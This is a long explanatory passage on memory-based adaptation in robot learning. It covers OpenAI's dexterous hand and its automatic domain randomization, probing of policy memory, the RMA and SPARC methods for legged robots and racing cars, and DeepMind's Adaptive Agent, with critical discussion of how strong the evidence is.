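In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI moved on to a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the recurrent policy reached a median of 13 targets, while two memoryless policies reached medians of 3.5 and 3 and often got stuck until time ran out. The two memoryless policies differed only in whether a second network used during training had memory.

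In a simulation without randomization, recurrent and memoryless policies reached the same performance in the same training time. The memoryless policy fell behind only when the dynamics varied, which suggests that the recurrent policy uses its memory to identify them.

However, OpenAI tested the three policies on the real hand at different times, and the hand broke and needed repair often enough to change its behaviour. When the team ran the same recurrent policy again a year later, after changes to the hardware and simulation, its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0, slightly below the memoryless policies' original averages of 4.7 and 4.6. The 2018 results may well reflect a real difference between the policies, but the condition of the hand can evidently produce an equally large gap.

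### Automatic domain randomization

With randomization, the policy for the block needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance it reached in 3 years without it. People also had to choose the randomization ranges by hand and keep checking them against the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) replaced this tuning with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

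Every randomized parameter has a lower and an upper limit. For the policy, both limits start at a value calibrated to the real robot, so training begins with a single environment. Half of the later runs, on average, are ordinary training runs in which every parameter takes a random value between its limits. The other half test the limits:

1. The algorithm picks one parameter and sets it to its lower or upper limit, while the others take random values as usual.
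2. The policy runs in this environment, and the algorithm records how many goals it reaches, up to 50.
3. Once a limit has 240 results, the algorithm averages them. If the average is at least 20 goals, the limit moves outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inwards by 0.02. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

The policy also trains on the data from these test runs.

The limits are in abstract units. For cube size, a value of λ multiplies the normal size by e^(0.15λ), so one step of 0.02 moves a limit by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, which is roughly λ = −1 to λ = 1, or about 50 net steps outwards at each end.

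Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width by the entropy per dimension,

H = (1/d) × the sum over all parameters of log(upper limit − lower limit),

where d is the number of parameters and the logarithm is natural. The unit is the nat per dimension. If every range has a width of 1, H is 0, and doubling every width adds 0.69. The quantity e^H is the geometric mean of the widths, so it serves as a typical width.

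The final ranges do not measure the policy's basin, because the algorithm tests one limit at a time. A policy can pass separately with a very small cube and with very low friction but fail when both occur together. It can also average 20 goals even if the hand drops the cube early in many trials.

ADR can only widen the ranges of parameters that the simulator already has. To cover effects the simulator lacks, Akkaya and colleagues added a second network that interferes with the hand's actions and pushes on the cube. This network is never trained, and its weights are drawn at random for each run. In simulation, it gave better transfer than trained adversarial networks, and they suggest that variety helps more than a strong adversary does.

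They also hypothesized that, with wide enough ranges, a network with memory should do better by learning a procedure that identifies the current environment, because its limited size prevents it from storing a separate solution for every environment. They call this emergent meta-learning. Because each policy had only one task, they use the term to mean learning about the environment's dynamics, which control engineers call online system identification.

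### Results on the real hand

A standard program works out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy carries out the moves one goal at a time. Each goal is either a flip, which brings another face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. The policy receives the goal and noisy readings of the fingertips' positions and of the cube's position, orientation and face angles. Unlike an RL² agent, it does not receive its last action or a reward. It also does not receive the hand's joint angles.

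Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues started from a solved cube and had the hand apply a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence takes 43 goals (26 turns and 17 flips), and they counted 22 as half. A trial ended after 50 goals, a drop, or 128 seconds without reaching the next goal.

| Training | Entropy per dimension | Average goals reached | Half scramble | Full scramble |
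|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, 2 weeks | −0.569 at most | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | 0.467 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, several months, widest ranges | 0.479 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, face angles from cameras | 0.479 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside a modified cube measured the face angles, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation. With cameras alone, the best policy's average fell by half. The 20% for a full scramble is two of ten trials, and a third trial stopped at 42 goals, one short.

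Automatic widening made the ranges nearly three times as wide, with a typical width e^H of 1.61 for the widest ranges and at most 0.57 for the hand-tuned ones. The wider ranges are not the only possible cause of the rise from 1.8 to 26.8 goals, because the best policy also trained for months with more computing power, while the team improved the simulation and changed the network. The two policies trained for two weeks are directly comparable, and they averaged 1.8 and 3.8 goals. The two long-trained policies differ by 9 goals although their ranges are almost equally wide, but chance could account for that difference because each had only ten trials.

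The easier block task gives a clearer comparison because training time, computing power and network design were equal. Policies trained with hand-tuned randomization ranges reached an average of 2.7 targets on the real hand, while those trained with ADR reached 13.3.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested the policy under conditions absent from training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and turns each time, but they did not measure a success rate to compare with the normal one. The blanket hides the cube and hand from view, so it tests how the system copes with poor observations more than with unfamiliar dynamics.

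### Changing the simulation in mid-run

None of these results shows whether the policy adapted or applied a single fixed rule that tolerates different dynamics, because Akkaya and colleagues did not include a memoryless policy for comparison in the Rubik's Cube project. Their evidence for adaptation comes from simulation, where they could change one thing at a time during a run.

OpenAI ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube up to 50 times, and recorded the time and failure rate for each flip. Without interference, the average time fell from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds for later ones, with most of the drop in the first few flips. Trials with face turns instead of flips gave similar results.

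The completion times include only trials that reached all 50 flips, so the set of environments stays the same from the first flip to the last. Otherwise, the average time per flip could fall without any flip getting faster. Suppose half of the simulated environments are easy and take 4 seconds per flip, and the other half are hard and take 6. If the policy dropped the cube in every hard environment before the tenth flip, the average over the trials still running would fall from 5 seconds to 4.

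The failure rates are not protected in this way, because a completed trial contains no failures. They would fall somewhat even for a policy that never adapted, since trials in the hardest environments tend to end first. The completion times are therefore better evidence of adaptation.

After the 10th and 30th flips, Akkaya and colleagues reset the policy's hidden state, which serves as its memory, and changed nothing else. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The increase was much smaller than the extra time for the first flip of a trial. They explain that the cube starts a trial in a random position but is already well placed in the hand when the memory is reset mid-trial. If so, much of the 1.6 seconds gained during a normal trial comes from a better grip on the cube rather than from knowledge of the dynamics.

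The wipe shows that the policy relies on its memory, but the memory it erases holds more than information about the dynamics. The policy also needs memory to work out the cube's speed from successive readings, because speed is not among its inputs. Akkaya and colleagues also found groups of units in the memory that were active during particular manoeuvres, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm.

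**Resampling the dynamics.** In another set of trials, they kept the memory and drew new values for all the randomized parameters. Completion times jumped and then came down again, and the policy failed more often than after a wipe. They suggest that it kept acting in ways that suited the old dynamics, like a policy in the sign example that has inferred b = +1 and keeps using it after the sign changes. The extra failures may also have occurred because a trial that reaches the tenth flip usually has dynamics the policy can handle, and a new draw may replace them with ones it can't.

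**Breaking a joint.** Here they locked a randomly chosen joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined. For comparison, they ran trials in which a joint was broken from the start, and in these both speed and reliability kept improving over all 50 flips. The hand broken in mid-run never quite caught up with the one broken from the start. They offer two explanations:

- The policy may have locked in some information about the intact hand and become less able to change it. This would be a general cost of relying on memory.
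- The policy with the joint broken from the start may simply be ahead, because it has had at least ten more flips in which to learn about the fault.

Breaking a joint and wiping the memory at the same moment could separate the two. If the policy then recovered faster than with its memory intact, old information must have been slowing its recovery. Akkaya and colleagues did not report such a test. Their trials also included a second disturbance after the 30th flip, so only the 20 flips between the two disturbances allow a clean comparison.

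Even a hand broken from the start never performed as well as an intact one. OpenAI's researchers take this as a sign that the policy cannot fully recover its performance. But a hand with a locked joint can do less, so even a policy told exactly which joint had failed might be slower. Without testing such a policy, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from imperfect adaptation and how much from the hand's lost ability.

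A locked joint also partly resembled conditions in training. The random network could override part of the policy's commands, more strongly for some joints than for others, so the policy had practised with joints that responded poorly. The test is somewhere between a stronger version of a familiar disturbance and a new kind of disturbance.

### Probing the memory

Akkaya and colleagues then checked whether the policy's memory contained information about the dynamics. They kept the policy's weights fixed and trained probes, which are small networks that predict some property from another network's internal state. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average, so guessing would be right half the time. They tested the probes on new environments.

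At the start of a run, the probes did little better than guessing. As the policy handled the cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose to over 80%, while accuracy for its mass stayed at 50–60%. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy stores what matters for the task. The block-turning policy held more information about mass than the Rubik's Cube policy. It tossed the block around, whereas the Rubik's Cube policy moved the cube slowly and deliberately.

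A finer probe divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins and gave a probability for each. Complete uncertainty over eight bins is 3 bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within 5 seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely bins. So the probe could narrow the size down to only about half of the range. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act optimally. The probe may also have missed some of the stored information, since they trained it only on memory states from 4.8 seconds into a run.

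They also compared block-turning policies with different amounts of randomization:

| Entropy per dimension | Training time | Accuracy for block size after 4.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.881 | 0.64 days | 0.68 |
| −0.135 | 4.37 days | 0.75 |
| 0.126 | 13.76 days | 0.79 |
| 0.305 | Longer, at larger scale | 0.83 |

The increase fits the hypothesis that wider ranges make a policy more likely to learn to identify its environment. But the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, so the table cannot show whether the ranges or the longer training raised the accuracy.

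### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the network's internal state contains the information in a form the probe can extract. It is less clear whether training put it there. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method for language models, that probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, because traces of the input survive inside them. The same could happen with the robot hand, since its fingertips probably sit further apart around a larger cube, and a recurrent network that merely mixed its recent inputs would keep some trace of that. Akkaya and colleagues did not report a probe of an untrained network.

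Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, made a similar comparison on Cassie, a two-legged robot. They trained some recurrent policies with 61 randomized parameters and others with none, then tried to decode the dynamics from each policy's memory. For most parameters, the decoder did about equally well in both cases, although the policies without randomized training had been trained on only one set of dynamics. The exception was the forward position of the pelvis's centre of mass, the most aggressively randomized parameter, where the average error was 1.8 mm with randomized training and 3.0 mm without.

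All ten recurrent policies with randomized training walked for at least 40 seconds on the real robot, compared with two of the ten without it. Probing the policies for joint mass or damping would have revealed little of this difference. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that the policies learned to tolerate variation in those parameters without identifying them.

Even if training did put the information there, the policy may not use it. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the original network are trained separately and for different purposes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of certain parts changed the answer, although probes found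 little information about the count there. The low probe accuracy for mass, 50–60%, is therefore only weak evidence that the hand's policy ignores mass.

We can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching what the network does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such interventions on features that a probe relied on, and the results suggest that many of them do not drive the model's behaviour. For the hand, one could replace the memory's record of a large cube with that of a small one and see whether the fingers close further. Akkaya and colleagues erased the whole memory but did not edit parts of it.

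## Rapid motor adaptation, from legged robots to unseen cars

OpenAI's researchers had to probe the robot hand's memory to find out what it stored about the dynamics. *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), uses a separate network to estimate the dynamics for its walking policy, so researchers can inspect the estimate. The robot, the A1, weighs about 12 kg and has four legs with three motors each. It senses its joints, its tilt and which feet touch the ground, but it has no camera.

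The earlier *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) also gave a legged robot's policy a compressed description of the dynamics. But to find the right description, the robot had to run the policy for 50 episodes of 5 to 10 seconds in each new situation. A robot slipping on wet rock would fall long before finishing these trials. RMA instead estimates the description from the last half second of walking.

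### Training in two phases

RMA first trains an informed policy in simulation, then replaces the information with an estimate from history.

**Phase 1.** The simulator supplies 17 hidden parameters, written e: the payload's mass and position (3 numbers), the strength of each motor (12), the friction (1) and the height of the ground under the feet (1). An encoder network μ compresses them into 8 numbers, z, which the base policy π uses to choose its action:

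z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

Here x_t is the robot's current state, 30 numbers for joint angles, joint speeds, tilt and foot contacts. The action a_t is a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and a simple controller converts these angles into torques. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and decreases with wasted energy, jerky movement, hard footfalls and slipping. Nothing specifies what the 8 numbers should mean, so the encoder learns to keep whatever information helps the policy walk.

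**Phase 2.** A real robot has no access to e, so a third network φ estimates z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 seconds:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1})

Training φ is ordinary supervised learning, since the true z is available in simulation. It minimizes the squared error ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖² while the encoder and base policy stay fixed. φ can estimate z because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on load, friction and motor strength. Phase 1 takes about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop with one GPU, and phase 2 takes 3 hours.

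Estimating 8 numbers instead of 17 avoids having to infer some values that the history doesn't determine. For example, the acceleration of a motorized cart on a level track is the motor's force divided by the cart's mass. If both double, the cart moves exactly as before, so the two cases can't be distinguished from its motion. The policy needs only the ratio, and an estimator that has to output force and mass separately makes errors that don't matter for control.

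On the robot, φ updates its estimate 10 times per second, and the base policy acts 100 times per second using the latest estimate. Friction and payload seldom change within a tenth of a second, but balance requires faster corrections. Kumar and colleagues also considered a single policy that takes the whole history as input. They found that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and that the robot's computer could run it only 10 times per second. Their results table doesn't include this policy, so readers can't tell from the table how much using two networks contributes.

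### Why the estimator trains on its own mistakes

The obvious way to collect data for phase 2 is to let the base policy walk with the true z and record what happens. But such runs contain only smooth walking. On a real robot, an error in ẑ makes the robot stumble, the stumble produces a history unlike any in training, and the next estimate may be worse still. RMA therefore repeats a different loop:

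1. Run the base policy with the estimator's current output ẑ. At the start φ is a random network, so the robot walks badly.
2. Store each history together with the true z.
3. Adjust φ to reduce its error on these histories, discard them and collect new ones.

The plant with the unknown sign shows another danger of recording informed runs. The informed policy applies u = −1.5bx, so the sign of the action relative to x reveals b. An estimator trained on such runs could reach zero error by inferring b from the action, without using the state's response. If that estimator is then put in control and guesses b = +1 when b is really −1, the policy applies −1.5x, the estimator again infers b = +1 from that action, and the state triples at every step. If the estimator's own guesses are used to choose the actions in the training runs, the action reveals only the guess, so the estimator has to learn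 from the plant's response.

Unlike RL², RMA does not train its policy to act to gain information, because the base policy receives z in phase 1 and stays unchanged in phase 2. The policy treats the current estimate as correct, which is called certainty equivalence. On the sign plant, if the estimate were b = 0, halfway between the two signs, such a policy would do nothing and learn nothing, like the controller that looks only one step ahead. A walking robot has an easier problem, because every step shows how its legs respond to commands.

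### The comparison in simulation

Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation on ranges slightly wider than the training ranges:

| Parameter | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 |
| Friction | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Motor strength (relative) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Centre of mass (cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Joint stiffness gain | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
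| Joint damping gain | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Chance of new values at each step | 0.004 | 0.01 |

None of the rows shows a new kind of change, and most of the extensions are small. But if the simulator draws each value uniformly and independently, at most about one test setting in ten lies inside the training range on all six physical parameters.

The dynamics also change more often in the test than in training, about once a second on average instead of every 2.5 seconds. The estimator looks back half a second, so about 40% of its windows contain a change of dynamics in the test, compared with 18% in training.

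The results are averages over three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes each:

| Policy | Success | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the parameters | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| One fixed robust policy | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| Explicit system identification | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| RMA with adaptation switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 |
| Search for z by trial runs | 41.7% | 0.95 |

Switching off adaptation lowers performance by 21.4 percentage points, but this overstates the value of adapting because the base policy learned to rely on z and never trained without it. The fixed robust policy is the fair comparison, because it trained without z from the start, with the same reward and network design, and could learn a gait that tolerates the whole range of parameters. Compared with the robust policy, RMA scores 11.1 points higher and the policy given the parameters scores 13.8 points higher,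 so RMA gets about 80% of the benefit of knowing them.

Explicit system identification, which estimates the 17 parameters, succeeded less often than the fixed policy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that recovering the parameters is difficult and unnecessary. The 2020 method in the last row adapts through trial runs and used 40,000 steps of experience, which is too slow for dynamics that change every second. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* reports that this method beat fixed robust policies on most skills. On a pacing gait copied from a dog, for example, it achieved a return above 0.6 in 50% of test environments, compared with 38% for the robust policy.

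### Oil, foam and heavy loads

The same RMA policy ran on the real A1 without further training. In the indoor comparisons, each method had five trials per task, or two if it failed badly, to protect the robot. RMA succeeded every time on a memory-foam mattress and on uneven foam, and in 80% of trials when stepping down 15 cm. With plastic over its feet, the robot crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet in 90% of runs. Outdoors, it never failed on sand, mud or tall grass, and it succeeded in 70% of trials on hiking-trail stairs and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles.

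Five trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, because a policy with a true success rate of only 55% would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

The tests cover all three senses of "unseen". In one run, Kumar and colleagues threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back as it walked. The load was within the training range, and training had included sudden changes. They also loaded the robot with up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight and is twice the training limit, and it still walked 3 m with a high success rate. Tests on foam and mud introduced a new kind of change, since the training simulation had only rigid ground.

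When the robot reached the oil, two of the eight numbers in the estimate ẑ shifted. The gait then returned roughly to its earlier rhythm, with somewhat higher knee torque, while ẑ stayed at its new level as long as the ground was slippery. Under the sandbag, two other numbers jumped and stayed at their new values. These plots each show a single run, so they illustrate how adaptation works but don't measure how reliable it is.

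With the estimator switched off and a payload above 8 kg, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward. At these loads, the policy without adaptation does almost as well as RMA if the target set only requires the robot to stay upright, but if the robot must also walk forward, only RMA succeeds.

Again, the policy without adaptation is a weak baseline. The only other baseline on the real robot was the manufacturer's controller, with which the robot began to sag at 8 kg and fell under heavier loads. The fixed robust policy never ran on the hardware, so the 11-point lead over it in simulation was not tested on the real robot.

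### A third phase for a two-legged robot

A biped falls more easily than a four-legged robot, so errors in the estimate matter more. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied RMA to Cassie, the two-legged robot from the probing experiments. Their encoder compressed 147 parameters into 8 numbers, and the estimator used about 2 seconds of history. The estimator's error remained substantial, probably because the robot's sensors do not reveal everything in z.

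To solve this, A-RMA adds a third training phase. The estimator stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the base policy again, with ẑ as its input instead of the true z. The policy can then learn how much to rely on the estimate. In principle, it could also learn movements that improve the estimate, which the original two phases never reward, but the experiments do not test whether it does.

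In simulated runs of up to 20 seconds with randomized dynamics, the average time before a fall was:

| Policy | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Estimate made at the first step, then frozen | 7.1 |
| RMA | 11.4 |
| A-RMA | 14.0 |
| Given the true z | 14.2 |

The third phase closed almost the entire gap between RMA and the policy given the true z. But these averages come from only ten episodes, and the base policy received more training than in RMA.

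Freezing the estimate is close to the intervention that was missing for the robot hand, and it shows that the policy's behaviour depends on ẑ. But an estimate made at the first step is based on almost no history, so the result doesn't show whether the policy needs constant updates or just one good estimate. Freezing ẑ after a few seconds of walking would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The gains over a fixed robust policy were smaller. In a more accurate simulator, the fixed policy stayed upright down to a friction coefficient of 0.3, the lowest value in training, while RMA and A-RMA reached 0.2. All three policies followed all 147 test combinations of forward and sideways speed. On the real robot, A-RMA towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg, crossed wet plastic and walked over foam and loose planks. Kumar and colleagues ran the towing and rough-ground tests only twice, with no other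 controller for comparison.

Researchers have since applied the method to robot arms and to hands that rotate objects, according to *DexFormer* (2026). *ZSL-RPPO* (2024) questions the two-phase design. It reports that when randomization gets stronger, RMA and a related method suffer from an "imitation gap," in which the policy working from history performs worse than the one given the parameters. It instead trains a recurrent policy directly, as OpenAI did for the robot hand.

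### One driver for a hundred unfamiliar cars

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) keeps RMA's networks but merges its two training phases. SPARC, short for "single-phase adaptation for robust control", trains an informed expert and a history-based adapter at the same time. The expert learns by reinforcement, and the adapter regularly copies most of the expert's network. The rest of the adapter estimates the expert's encoding of the hidden parameters from the last 50 observations and actions. Because the encoder is still learning, the estimator's target keeps changing. However, there is no need to choose which version of the expert to freeze before a second phase, and training can continue indefinitely.

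The adapter also drives the car during training, for the same reason that RMA's estimator controls the robot during its own training. Grooten and colleagues tested the effect of this by having the expert drive instead. The share of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap fell from 89.0% to 85.4% on the longest track and didn't change on the other two. For familiar cars, training with the expert driving gave slightly better results on two of the three tracks.

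The main test uses Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game with about 500 cars. An algorithm scored how unusual each car is, based on features such as mass, length, weight distribution and type of drive. The policies were trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the remaining 100 or so. These include a tiny racing kart, a heavy pickup truck and an extremely fast concept car. This split is harder than a random one, although the test cars mostly differ in features that also varied among the training cars.

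The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap, followed by the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver (lower is faster). A car that doesn't finish counts as 2 in that average. Each method had three training runs.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 95.2% / 1.064 | 81.9% / 1.175 | 100% / 0.956 |
| History as a direct input | 92.6% / 1.083 | 86.7% / 1.120 | 99.3% / 0.955 |
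| RMA | 97.1% / 1.056 | 78.0% / 1.300 | 100% / 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1% / 1.049 | 89.0% / 1.120 | 100% / 0.963 |
| Told the car's features | 90.9% / 1.135 | 89.6% / 1.118 | 85.3% / 1.135 |

SPARC completed laps with a larger share of the unfamiliar cars overall than any other policy that was not told the car's features. It beat the memoryless policy by about three percentage points on Grand Valley and seven on the Nürburgring. The memoryless policy can handle most of the unfamiliar cars, so for these a single driving style, corrected by what the policy observes from moment to moment, is enough. RMA did worse than the memoryless policy on the Nürburgring, and Grooten and colleagues suspect that RMA's estimator overfits to the one frozen version of the expert.

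SPARC's faster average on Grand Valley is due in large part to the penalty for unfinished laps. On completed laps alone, the memoryless policy averages about 1.02 and SPARC about 1.03. SPARC's figure includes a few more cars, probably difficult ones, so these averages don't show which policy is faster in the same car. On Catalunya, where both policies finished with every car, the memoryless policy was faster. It was also faster with familiar cars on all three tracks.

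The policy given the car's features did worse than the memoryless policy on two tracks, so its performance is not an upper limit here. Perhaps it did worse because it received feature values unlike any in training and responded poorly to them. In RMA's simulation test, where the parameters went only slightly outside their training ranges, the policy given those parameters performed best.

In a more controlled experiment, Grooten and colleagues varied the engine power and mass of a single car. They trained the policies on 75% to 125% of the normal values and tested them on 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of cases, RMA in 99.2% and the memoryless policy in 98.8%. The other policies failed mostly with light, powerful cars.

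They also trained simulated bodies to run in wind and tested them in winds up to twice as strong. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SPARC had an average return of 10,018, clearly better than the memoryless policy's 5,725. On a one-legged hopper, it scored slightly lower than the policy that takes history as a direct input (1,348 against 1,367). On a two-legged walker, it scored 32 points higher than the memoryless policy, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty.

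### A change in the game's physics

In March 2025, an update to Gran Turismo 7 slightly changed how its cars behave. Policies trained before the update could therefore face a change that no experimenter had designed. On Grand Valley, the shares of unfamiliar cars completing a lap were:

| Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| History as a direct input | 94.2% | 72.8% |
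| RMA | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Told the car's features | 93.2% | 91.3% |

SPARC lost one percentage point, while the memoryless policy lost 18. Memory alone doesn't explain the difference, because the policy that took history as a direct input lost more than that. The informed policy lost only two points, although it has no memory and received no information about the update. One explanation is that information about the car was enough to cope with the new physics, and that SPARC inferred the kind of car from its history and may not have detected the update at all. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 103, so they seem to come from one trained policy per method, and another training run could give a different ranking.

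The memoryless policy might also have done better with different training. SPARC's experiments kept the dynamics fixed within each training episode. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained policies without memory while the physics changed during each episode, then tested them under fixed physics inside and outside the training range. In a racing task with a shifting payload, the typical score rose from 104 to 592 for policies that received no information about the payload. It rose from 92 to 131 for a simulated walker, and from 410 to 463 for balancing a pole on a cart. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they come from the best of many schedules for changing the physics, selected using the same scores. Even so, part of an adaptive policy's lead may disappear when the memoryless policy gets the best available training.

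### Correcting the estimate by gradient descent

RMA's estimator calculates ẑ in a single pass and has no way to check it. SCOUT, a method for robot arms from Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, checks its estimate against what happened. A vector q describes the hidden dynamics, and two networks use it. One chooses the action, and the other, f, predicts the outcome. After each attempt, SCOUT compares the predictions with the observed outcomes and changes q to reduce the error:

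L(q) = average over past attempts of ‖f(q, a, o) − E(o′)‖²

q ← q − α∇L(q)

Here o and o′ are the observations before and after action a, E is a network that compresses the outcome, and α is the step size. All network weights stay fixed at run time, unlike in Nagabandi and colleagues' planner, which changed its weights as it ran. Training sets the weights and the starting value of q so that a few such steps lead to better actions. The training data includes wrong actions because the method has to learn from mistakes at run time.

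In one test, a simulated robot had to open doors that looked alike but opened in four different ways. Without adaptation, it fully opened 61% of them within 20 steps. With a policy that takes past attempts as an input, it opened 68%. With SCOUT, it opened 83% using one gradient step per update and 97% using five. On five other tasks, SCOUT's lead over the policy with history was much smaller. For example, picking up an unevenly weighted bar took 2.8 attempts on average with SCOUT and 3.4 with the policy with history. Li and colleagues attribute the large gap on the doors to that task's longer histories, which the policy with history has to summarize in one pass.

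They also tested SCOUT on hidden parameter values missing from training. They divided each parameter's range into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on all five. When sliding a brick with unknown friction, SCOUT needed 3.1 attempts on the trained segments and 3.4 on the untrained ones. When picking up the bar, it needed 2.3 and 4.6, while a non-adaptive policy trained on the full range needed 5.0. SCOUT therefore lost most of its advantage on this task, even though it only had to interpolate between trained segments. These tasks allow repeated attempts, whereas a legged robot may not be able to try again after a fall.

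Two other papers from 2026 return to legged robots. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a real four-legged Go2 adapted within half a second to a fully locked leg and a 5 kg payload, while non-adaptive methods failed under these conditions. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), the policy keeps training on the robot itself, using a learning signal that needs no labelled data. The method worked on a Go2 with a weight attached to its calf, and earlier adaptation methods failed when the terrain became rocky.

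Slower adaptation can still help when there is time for it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of real-world data for each new condition, used it to correct a learned model of the dynamics, and retrained the policy inside that model. The original policy, trained with domain randomization, failed every trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on oil. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. The comparison doesn't include a policy that adapts from history, so it is unclear whether half a second of walking would have been enough to adapt.

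## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and later agents that work out hidden rules

The hidden parameters of a walking robot or a racing car are mostly quantities, such as friction or mass, and a small error in estimating them usually causes a small error in control. A game can instead hide a rule, such as whether two objects combine or destroy each other. A player who doesn't know the rule can't act on an average of the two possibilities, just as no compromise gain works for the plant with the unknown sign.

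DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) works out hidden rules by experimenting. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it the same way as RL², by reinforcement learning over many tasks with memory kept from trial to trial, but with a much larger network and billions of tasks.

### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that it sees through a first-person camera. A task consists of a world (the terrain, the objects and the starting positions), a game and sometimes other players. The game sets a goal, a condition that either holds or doesn't at any moment. AdA receives the goal in coded form and earns reward only while the goal holds, so it earns more by reaching the goal sooner.

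Games also have production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects to create. When the condition is met, the objects named in it vanish and the listed objects, if any, appear.

The task designers can hide this information in several ways:

- They can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists.
- They can mask an object wherever it occurs in the rules. Masked objects carry numbers, so the agent can tell two of them apart.
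- They can mask the relation in a condition. The agent then knows which objects matter but not what has to happen between them.

In the notation of the sign example, θ is now a list of rules. It stays fixed for a whole episode, and every trial starts from the same state except for the direction the agent faces. What the agent learns in one trial therefore still holds in the next. A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and the agent acts 7.5 times per second.

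### One held-out task, trial by trial

In Wrong Pair Disappears, a task that was not in its training, AdA has to find out which objects combine usefully and which combination is a dead end.

A simplified version shows how memory helps. Suppose a room contains three objects, and the goal requires a fourth, which only one of the three possible pairs produces. If either of the other pairs touches, both objects vanish, leaving one object and no way to succeed before the reset. A policy that forgets everything at each reset and picks a pair at random succeeds with probability 1/3 in every trial. A policy that remembers which pairs it has tried succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 from the third onwards. Memory within a single trial would not be enough, because the agent can't undo a wrong choice.

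AdA behaves similarly in the real task. With only one or two trials, it combines objects in different ways and comes across either the solution or the dead end. Once it has found the solution, it repeats it in later trials and collects the right objects more efficiently. When it has eight trials, its reward in the last one is close to that of a copy of AdA that Bauer and colleagues trained further on the test tasks.

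DeepMind's researchers call the early stage of AdA's behavior "hypothesis-driven exploration", but the trajectories don't show whether AdA represents hypotheses about the rules. A policy that tried new pairs of objects and repeated whatever worked would behave in much the same way. AdA also depends on the reset to bring back objects it has destroyed, and a robot that breaks something on its first attempt has no such reset.

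### Training at the edge of the agent's ability

Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Each training episode uses one task and lasts one to six trials.

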